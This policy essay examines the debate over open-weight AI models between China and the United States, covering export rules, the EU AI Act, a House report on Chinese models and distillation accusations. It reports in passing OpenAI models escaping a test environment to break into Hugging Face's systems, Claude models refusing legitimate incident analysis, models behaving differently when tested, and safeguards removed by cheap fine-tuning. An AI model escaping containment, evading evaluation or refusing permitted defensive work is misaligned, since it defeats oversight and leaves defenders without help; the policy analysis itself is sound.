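The letter's signatories also claim that open models help defenders against hackers, and one incident supports them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with two Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. It then made progress with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Brookings. A closed-model developer could also have solved this problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. But Hugging Face needed help during an attack, and it could use GLM without asking anyone.

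The same freedom helps attackers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The Hugging Face case cannot settle this, because it is one example of a defender benefiting and there is no evidence here of how many attackers did.

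Open weights let researchers repeat an experiment on a saved copy of the same model, whereas a hosted model may change or disappear between trials. Researchers can also use the weights to study which internal calculations produce an answer. But to tell whether a model solved an exam question or had seen the answer during training, they also need the training data.

In 2025, American officials wrote that academic research often relies on access to both a model's weights and its training data. Most of the models they hoped to encourage are released without the data. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, describes the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 as fully open, but they are mostly small. Scientists can therefore study small models thoroughly, but they can currently study the most capable open models only in part.

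*Open-Source AI* (2025), a research report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues more broadly that openness lets more people use, adjust, study and create models, so that AI no longer belongs only to technical circles. The report also warns against taking these benefits for granted and ends by proposing "responsible" open-source AI. This puts it closer to the Action Plan than to the unconditional clause of 2023.

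One argument for open release is that it would make power less concentrated. If three companies supply the models that hospitals, schools and ministries depend on, those companies can raise prices, change the rules or fail all at once. The American letter calls such a system a set of "single points of failure". Brookings also warns of regulatory capture, in which the leading companies help write rules that keep new competitors out.

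Chinese officials apply the argument to countries as well as companies. In September 2026 Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, told a training workshop with participants from 37 countries that AI might make "the rich richer and the strong stronger". He warned against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise it, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

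Downloadable weights reduce a supplier's power over the model a customer already has, but do not entitle the customer to the next one. The Manhattan Institute complains that American open releases are voluntary and one-off, so developers cannot plan around them, and Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed shows that Chinese releases can stop too. After a full release, another group could in principle continue the work without the original developer, but it would need comparable computing power. Openness therefore reduces the power of model owners much more than that of the owners of chips and data centres.

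### DeepSeek R1 and China's interest in openness

When China published its open-source clause in October 2023, the best-known open models were American, led by Meta's Llama 2, so China was largely asking other countries to share. On 20 January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason through a problem in steps before answering. It competed with leading American models at a lower cost, and President Trump called it a "wake up call", according to congressional testimony from the R Street Institute. Days later Alibaba announced a version of Qwen that outperformed it.

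R1 surprised Washington even though, as Fist noted, DeepSeek's research was public and people knew it relied on American chips. The surprise changed what each side thought possible. Loke and Casper write in The Wire China that R1 gave the Chinese state and market confidence that the country could innovate near the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power. Chinese diplomats also had something to offer, since a famous Chinese company was now releasing models on the open-source terms they called for. In the United States, OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since 2019.

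China has several reasons of its own to favour openness, including its shortage of advanced chips. If one company trains a large model and publishes it, other Chinese companies can build on its weights instead of using scarce computing power to repeat the work. This is presumably part of what the Action Plan means by avoiding redundant investment. Foreign users who download the model run it on their own chips, including chips that American rules forbid Chinese companies to buy. Loke and Casper report that Chinese policymakers value open models as a way to reduce the effect of those export controls and to modernise Chinese industry faster.

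Another reason to release models openly is to influence technical standards. A programmer who builds a product on Qwen learns its quirks, writes tools for it and will probably look at the next Qwen first. If enough people do this, Chinese choices about formats and interfaces become the norm without a vote at any standards body. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), published by the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly predicts that the models developers build on will become the infrastructure of the world's AI systems.

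Releasing a model openly can also help a company sell other products. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and a company that tries Qwen for free may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it. Moonshot and DeepSeek have smaller businesses, but they too can charge for hosting, and a free model is good advertising for a company that foreign customers have barely heard of. Brookings compares this with Linux and Android, open systems that support very profitable products, though it concedes that investors still put far less money into open-model companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

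### The American version

Six months after R1, the Trump White House made its own case for open-source and open-weight models in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan argues that start-ups can use these models without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments can keep sensitive data in-house, and that academic research needs them. China advertises much the same benefits. The plan adds that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that America needs "leading open models founded on American values".

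The policies in this passage are modest. Developers remain free to decide whether to publish their models. The government would make computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain, expand a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers and data, and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan doesn't pay anyone to build open models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) still described the support as unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States shared.

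That worry appears in the plan just above the passage praising open models. The White House tells a government testing centre to check Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. So from the start Washington favoured open models in general but distrusted the ones China published.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched top American models in several areas. Senior US officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the makers of Chinese open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Much of the industry objected. An open letter supporting open-weight models had 32 signatories on its first day, 24 July, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support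 for open-weight AI models* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that a ban would also hurt Americans. Once weights are public, he said, American companies can build on them without sending anything back to China. He said that labelling such models as tainted would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). His argument is supported by the fact that many large American open models began as adaptations of Chinese ones.

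The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August it told leading laboratories that its voluntary safety testing would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said around the same time that open-source AI had a "tremendous role". But official support remained patchy, and the White House left open-weight AI off its list of fifteen critical technologies later that month (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

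Members of Congress have tried to turn the preference for American models into law. In September a House committee advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and have the Commerce Department publicly compare them with "foreign adversary" ones on cost, adoption and performance, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, its sponsor. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times accused the bill of "blatant double standards" in *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, arguing that the essence of open source is sharing without barriers.

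The charge is partly fair. If open weights are valuable because anyone can inspect and adapt them, then Kimi's are valuable for the same reason as Ergo's. But the bill would not close any models, and a government can favor a type of product and warn about particular suppliers without contradicting itself, as it might with medicines. Whether the warnings are sound, including the warning that American firms will become dependent on Chinese models, depends on evidence about those models.

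Reuters reports that by November officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage that use without banning it. Some supporters of open release would rather the United States compete with Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the country to make safer open-weight models a national priority, arguing that it will otherwise cede the field to China. The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting American laboratories from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open models on a schedule, after independent risk tests.

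### Arguments from interested parties

Nearly everyone who argues about open release stands to gain or lose money from it. Forlini points out that more open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, and that Replit, a coding company that builds on other companies' models, benefits from lower prices. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure from cheaper Chinese rivals, and the New York Times reports that both lobbied privately for restrictions on them, although OpenAI signed the letter. Amodei publicly opposes banning open models, calling a ban protectionist and ineffective. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power.

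China's interests are therefore not a special reason to reject its case. Anyone can check many of the claims here without trusting the person who makes them. Prices are public, for example, and a bank can test whether an open model runs on its own servers. Self-interest is a better reason for doubt when only the interested party has the evidence, as with Moonshot's unverified figures for its safety measures, or when the claim is a forecast, such as the letter's prediction that openness will favour defenders.

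Statements that go against the speaker's interests also deserve more credit. The companies that signed the letter want fewer restrictions on open models, yet they concede that the developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei's opposition to a ban deserves some credit too, because a ban would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

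China's motives matter most for predicting what it will do next. Releasing models openly suits a country that is catching up, is short of chips and wants foreign users. Some of those reasons will weaken if Chinese companies reach the frontier or can earn more by selling access. The word "non-sensitive" already lets Beijing change course without renouncing its policy. A country that has downloaded Kimi can keep using it whatever Moonshot decides later, but if it is counting on future versions, it is relying on China's interests staying the same.

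## The case for holding back the most capable models

The case for holding back the most capable models starts from the fact that a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, whether from a government or a criminal gang. Most people who make this case accept that open release does more good than harm for ordinary models. They argue that above some level of capability, a developer should wait for evidence that release is safe before publishing the weights.

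### The argument from irreversibility

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. | Fact |
| The developer cannot see what people do with private copies, or block them. | Fact |
| Whoever holds the weights can weaken the model's safeguards. | Fact, with today's safeguards |
| One release makes the model available to every state, company and armed group at once. | Fact, though large models are expensive to run |
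| Some models can help people cause catastrophic harm, or soon will. | Forecast |
| Developers should not publish such models without evidence that release is safe. | Value judgement |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research behind the factual steps in this argument. Governments commissioned this series of reports after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and China is among the more than 30 countries and organisations with a nominee on the advisory panel. The report finds that taking a model down from sites such as Hugging Face deters many casual users but not determined ones. Companies that have built products on an open model also inherit its faults. Attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a release can undermine safeguards on models that other companies kept private.

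Nobody has shown a safeguard that reliably survives a determined attacker, but safeguards may improve. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. If researchers found a safeguard that people who download a model could not undo, much of the case for withholding the most capable models would disappear.

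Hostile states could still steal weights that developers withhold. No theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but the safety report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

It is much harder to establish whether any model is dangerous enough to withhold. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These tests did not prove that the models were dangerous, but a developer who released a comparable model openly could not have relied on filters on a hosted service to limit the risk.

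The last step depends on the fact that a developer can correct the mistake of withholding a model by publishing it later, but cannot recall a published one. Suppose that waiting six months for more tests would mean losing some benefit, B, and that the tests have a probability p of revealing a danger serious enough to stop the release. If releasing the model anyway would then do harm D, waiting is worthwhile when p × D is greater than B. If p is 1%, the harm must be more than 100 times the lost benefit to justify waiting. Nobody knows p or D for a frontier model, so people who agree on all the facts in the table can still disagree about whether to wait.

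The calculation also assumes that tests can find the danger, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. It further assumes that nobody else will publish an equally capable model in the meantime. Delay also does some harm that is just as permanent, because a clinic can't later make up for six months without a useful model.

OpenAI has given one example of what evidence of safety might look like. Before it published gpt-oss in 2025, it fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes and reported that the resulting versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This is a better test than asking the original model dangerous questions, because it measures what an attacker could do by modifying the weights. It still shows only what OpenAI's own staff could do with the methods available then, and attackers can keep working on the weights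 indefinitely.

### Who wants a limit

Bengio and colleagues write that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what people could do by fine-tuning them, but they make no specific policy recommendations. They think the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Two of their senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the discussion is not purely Western, although advisers do not necessarily endorse the text.

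Other researchers want firmer limits while keeping most models open. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, holds that nobody can contain a released model and that existing regulations cannot contain the resulting risks, but it rejects a simple choice between open and closed. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper propose that China and the United States work towards shared standards for high-risk open models, and potentially red lines for both open and closed ones. They favour open models and fear that a disaster caused by one, a "Chernobyl Moment", would turn the public in both countries against all open models.

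Laboratories that keep their strongest models closed also sell access to them, so keeping them closed is little evidence of the laboratories' views on safety. Turning away paying customers is stronger evidence, and Anthropic does this by restricting Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations it has verified. Anthropic's Amodei, who opposes a ban on open models, proposed in September 2026 placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, with checkpoints that activate when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities, according to an interview in The Indian Express with Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology. These measures would also constrain closed models, and would apply before any decision about release.

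### Western policy from 2024 to 2026

No Western government covered here has adopted a general ban on publishing powerful models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, considered restricting open weights, monitoring them or simply promoting them. It recommended that the government watch for emerging risks but not restrict the weights of currently available systems (NTIA fact sheet, 2024). NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises against restricting them "at this time" and says the government should be able to respond quickly if specific risks appear.

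The NTIA thought the evidence was too thin to recommend anything stronger. It wrote that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also admitted that it had little insight into future models. Its advice was therefore about the models of 2024, so supporters of openness can cite its conclusion while critics cite the condition attached to it.

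Six months later, on 15 January, another Commerce Department agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, calls this the first export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations, and the Bureau would normally have refused, except for the United States' closest partners. The Bureau used a version of the irreversibility argument, reasoning that a terrorist group that obtained the weights could gain permanent access to everything the model could do, and that one leak would be hard to contain.

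But the Bureau exempted published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a Kenyan company, but could have posted the same file online without one, for anyone in Kenya or China to download. The Bureau said this followed its usual practice on published material. It also said that it knew of no open model trained with that much computing power, that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now". Five days after the rule appeared, DeepSeek released R1, and the gap between open and closed models looked much smaller.

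The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. Any new open model that surpassed the previous best, including a Chinese one, would therefore have loosened the controls on closed American models.

None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, claiming it would have stifled American innovation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). According to Steptoe, the administration also believed the rule would damage diplomatic relations and said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime.

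The European Union went further by imposing binding duties on open developers. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 53*. Kimi's licence might not qualify, because some large hosts need Moonshot's permission.

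The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for widespread risks to society from the most capable models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these models carry additional obligations even when they are open-source. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't forbid publishing them, but a developer that releases a model openly has to do nearly all of its risk reduction before release.

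Models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations may fall into this category, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. That is a tenth of the American threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated as six operations per weight in use for each training token. With about 104 billion weights in use per token, Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, a fairly ordinary amount of training for a large model. It would cross the American threshold after about 160 trillion. A computing threshold is easy to check, but a small change in where governments set it can determine whether it covers a leading open model.

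On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed the signing of a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). In the June order, Trump told officials to design classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. He also put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold now depends on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks instead of the computing used to train it.

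Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and officials choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids and other essential services can find and fix weaknesses early. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

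All of this is voluntary. Trump specified that the section creates no authority to require a licence to develop or publish a model. The White House denied that it was overseeing models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

The order doesn't mention open weights. An open developer could use the same process by giving officials and trusted partners access to its model before releasing the weights. But the administration said in August that its voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, whose release can't be reversed.

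### Incumbents, defenders and other countries

Critics are at least partly right that a limit on open release would protect the companies already in the lead. If a model is too dangerous to publish but safe enough to host with filters, OpenAI can still sell access to it, while a company whose business depends on giving weights away could not offer it. A high threshold would not affect most of the market, since the great majority of downloads are of models far too small to reach it. But it would affect the few open developers that compete with the leading laboratories and hold down prices for the most capable models.

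Governments could reduce this advantage by applying the same tests to closed models before launch and by keeping the leading companies from setting the threshold. They could also make the limit temporary, so that developers could publish their models once defenders had prepared. None of these measures would fully remove the burden on open developers.

A limit could also leave defenders without tools they need. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this in 2025, when it listed small research groups working on cyber defence among the users of open weights. Hugging Face later relied on an open Chinese model during a real attack. One answer is to give defenders the model first. In the June order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse to find and fix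 software flaws. If a developer publishes the weights without such a head start, attackers get the model on the same day as a hospital's security staff, who then have to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes.

Early access helps only the defenders who receive it. An American utility may get it, but a hospital in Nairobi that runs much of the same software probably won't. Early access also helps less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a company can distribute a software fix in hours, while a new vaccine takes months at best. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

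The objection that one country's limit cannot bind another is harder to answer. An American rule would not stop Moonshot from publishing a comparable model, and the Bureau itself said that controlling models already available from foreign sources would be ineffective. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Loke and Casper put the gap at a few months. American restraint alone would therefore delay the open release of comparable models by months, and the delay would be valuable only if people used it to fix weaknesses.

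One open release makes a model available to everyone, so restraint works only if nearly all developers exercise it. The least cautious developer in effect decides for all the others. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%.

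The EU has shown that a government can put some pressure on foreign developers. A company based outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the market, so a Chinese company that wants European customers faces the same duties as an American one. But this pressure works only on companies that want those customers. The weakness of national limits is a good reason to seek an agreement with China, though it does not mean that publishing a dangerous model would be harmless.

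### Why Beijing hears a limit on China

A general limit on open release would affect China more than the United States today. The leading American laboratories already keep their most capable models closed, so they would lose little. Chinese open developers would lose their main way of reaching foreign users who distrust Chinese hosting, and Beijing would lose part of its response to the chip controls.

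American officials and executives have often linked safety with keeping the American lead. The Bureau's 2025 rule, which controlled both model weights and chips, contained warnings about terrorists but also treated US technological leadership as a security interest in its own right. For approved data-centre companies from outside America's circle of close partners, which meant most of the world, the Bureau set chip allowances that would keep them "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind the frontier. China remained under stricter controls.

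Amodei's essay of September 2026 has the same problem. Zhao points out that it combines slower development with blocking chip sales to China, restricting unauthorised distillation and preventing the theft of weights. Beijing is therefore likely to judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as on safety. Amodei can reply that slowing down would be reckless if a rival used the time to overtake. The slowdown and the restrictions are consistent from an American point of view, but from Beijing's they amount to a request that China accept staying behind the United States.

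Chinese officials would also ask who decides which models are too dangerous. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides, using classified tests. No Chinese company could be expected to hand over an unreleased model for those tests, just as Anthropic would not send one to China's Ministry of State Security. Loke and Casper warn that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards against each other.

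China could have selfish reasons for opposing a limit and still be wrong about the danger. Its companies' models would be as hard to recall as American ones, and attackers also target Chinese hospitals and banks. Beijing has not rejected a capability limit outright. When Reuters asked on 14 September about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. As Zhao notes, the spokesman was responding to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular mechanism for slowing down.

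## The American case against relying on Chinese open models

Many American officials who want to limit Chinese open models object to the companies that make them and the government those companies answer to, not to open weights themselves. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to Amazon's Ergo, however many people copy it. The fullest statement of this position is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a classified annex, published on 20 November 2026. It was written by two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

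The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that AI models will be even harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

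They make five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose the models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms also sell training data to Chinese laboratories.
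4. China deliberately uses open release to make the world depend on its models, and has begun to make money from that dependence.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

### What American companies do with the models

The first two findings have the best evidence, most of it from three companies that answered the committees' questions. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

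DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the committees that it had made "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models. It counted any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so its total spending could have been as little as $125,000. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. Such use is hard to track partly because a free download leaves no contract or invoice.

The federal government has also used the models. Reuters found in September that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to The Straits Times.

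On the lack of an American alternative, the chairmen cite a ranking, which predates Ergo, in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. In a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they also acknowledged that companies have sensible reasons for choosing Chinese open models, listing lower costs, customisation and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers.

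### Dependence

The companies' answers do not fit the Huawei comparison well. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses to other models almost immediately, though replacing one model built into a larger system might take six months. China's experience also suggests that users of open weights can switch to other models. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's open-weight Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and later produced competitive models of their own.

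Dependence on future models is a more serious worry. If American open developers can't match Chinese prices and give up, their customers will need whatever Chinese companies publish next, on whatever terms those companies set. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how such a lead could grow. According to the summary on longform.social, open models attract users, use leads to improvements, and the better models attract more users. Private use adds little to this loop because the developer never sees it, but the developer can learn from adaptations and tools that users publish.

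The chairmen's evidence that Beijing intends this outcome is mixed. China's State Council, its cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but Washington also wants its open models to become global standards. Researchers at a Chinese state academy went further and described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen infer from such writing that the government plans to create dependence. That is possible, but the researchers may not be describing what the government has decided.

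The chairmen say China has begun to profit, citing new licences that make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. Ergo's licence has a similar clause, with the same $20 million threshold as Kimi's. The clause is therefore better evidence that Moonshot wants revenue than that Beijing is deliberately exploiting reliance on Chinese models. The chairmen also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would support their case more directly.

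### Hidden behaviour and weak security

When the investigation began in April, Moolenaar said that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" and that their makers could give Airbnb's data to the Chinese government, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The claim about data applies mostly to hosted services. His committee found in 2025 that DeepSeek's chatbot sent users' data to China and altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report On DeepSeek* (2025). Airbnb, however, uses Qwen on American servers, so it doesn't have to send Alibaba any data to use the model.

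Running a model locally doesn't remove faults in its weights. The chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics sensitive in China. A customer could easily miss this, since few people testing a coding tool would mention a topic such as Tibet. The finding doesn't prove sabotage, because training a model to avoid certain topics might also damage its work on unrelated tasks, but insecure code is a problem for the customer either way.

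The chairmen did not show that any of the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or data leak, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Uren, who supports their main recommendation, calls their account of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system might have hard-to-detect flaws. That is true, but a buyer can still reasonably ask how likely it is that someone planted a flaw deliberately.

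In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to ignore security to cut costs. DoorDash, however, told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted and checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A matching hash confirms that nobody has changed the file since its developer published it, but can't be used to detect a behaviour the developer trained into the model.

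Under the same finding, the chairmen describe a model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, that can build complete cyberattack tools. Its refusal rate reportedly fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. This is a serious argument about open release but a weak one against using Chinese models, because hackers would still have Z.ai's model even if Airbnb stopped using Chinese models. The same applies to the attacks on South Korean banks that the chairmen mention.

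### Distillation from American models

The main public source for the distillation charge is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory of 8 September by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and describe the practice as the core of these companies' development strategy.

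In the alleged method, a company buys many premium subscriptions and shares them among its developers. It also sends questions through resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where the requests come from, and switches to another route when one is blocked. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports a more specific accusation, that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

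The agencies' account is a formal accusation that no court has tested. Even if accurate, it doesn't show how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the roughly 16 trillion in an ordinary training run for a large model. A small amount can still matter a great deal, because developers teach skills such as reasoning with far smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. The published volume is therefore consistent with the chairmen's finding but doesn't prove it.

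Some of the accusations are also tentative. On 22 July Kratsios said Moonshot "may have" run a covert distillation platform. That week OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The chairmen speak of "stolen intelligence". The agencies say that the companies broke American developers' terms of use. If true, that is a breach of contract, but whether it is also theft is a separate legal question. The chairmen also complain about business that involves no deception, citing a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms, which prepare training examples, earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories.

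Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is a better reason to penalise the developer than to fear the model, because it doesn't make the model a tool for spying on its users. Customers may still get weaker protection from a distilled model, because it can acquire the original model's skills without the filters that run on the original developer's servers.

### State links

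The US government has acted against at least one of these developers, Z.ai, by placing it on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which restricts what American companies may export to it. The chairmen also report that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing are sustaining leading Chinese developers through heavy losses. These allegations concern specific forms of support, so outsiders can at least partly check them in company records.

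The agencies hedge their claim about the Chinese government's role in distillation. They write that it was "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered it.

The worry that Beijing might corrupt a published model rests mainly on inference. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, which gives Beijing a legal basis for asking a developer to plant a flaw in open weights. None of the public evidence here shows that it has done so. Even without such evidence, the risk would be worth taking seriously in a power station's control system, but precaution is harder to justify for a model that summarises Airbnb refund requests.

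### The recommendations

The chairmen make twelve recommendations. The most ambitious is a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and federal agencies as guaranteed customers. It would also let American open developers lawfully use the country's frontier models to train their own, in effect permitted distillation. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate this.

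The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, with narrow waivers, and remove them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The rule for contractors could reach far into the private sector, since a software company might have to stop using a coding tool built on a Chinese model for its government projects. But the chairmen do not propose a general ban on private use.

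To help customers find out what they are running, the chairmen also recommend a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models and components in a product. They want the government to test Chinese models systematically, share information about threats, set up an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents, and act against unauthorised distillation.

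### The executive branch in 2026

The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but other officials blocked them because they feared harming innovation, according to Axios reporting cited in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026).

The public campaign began on 23 April 2026, when Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. He alleged they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The State Department then took the accusation to other governments. Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would lead officials to consider sanctions against offenders, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying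 by Chinese firms*.

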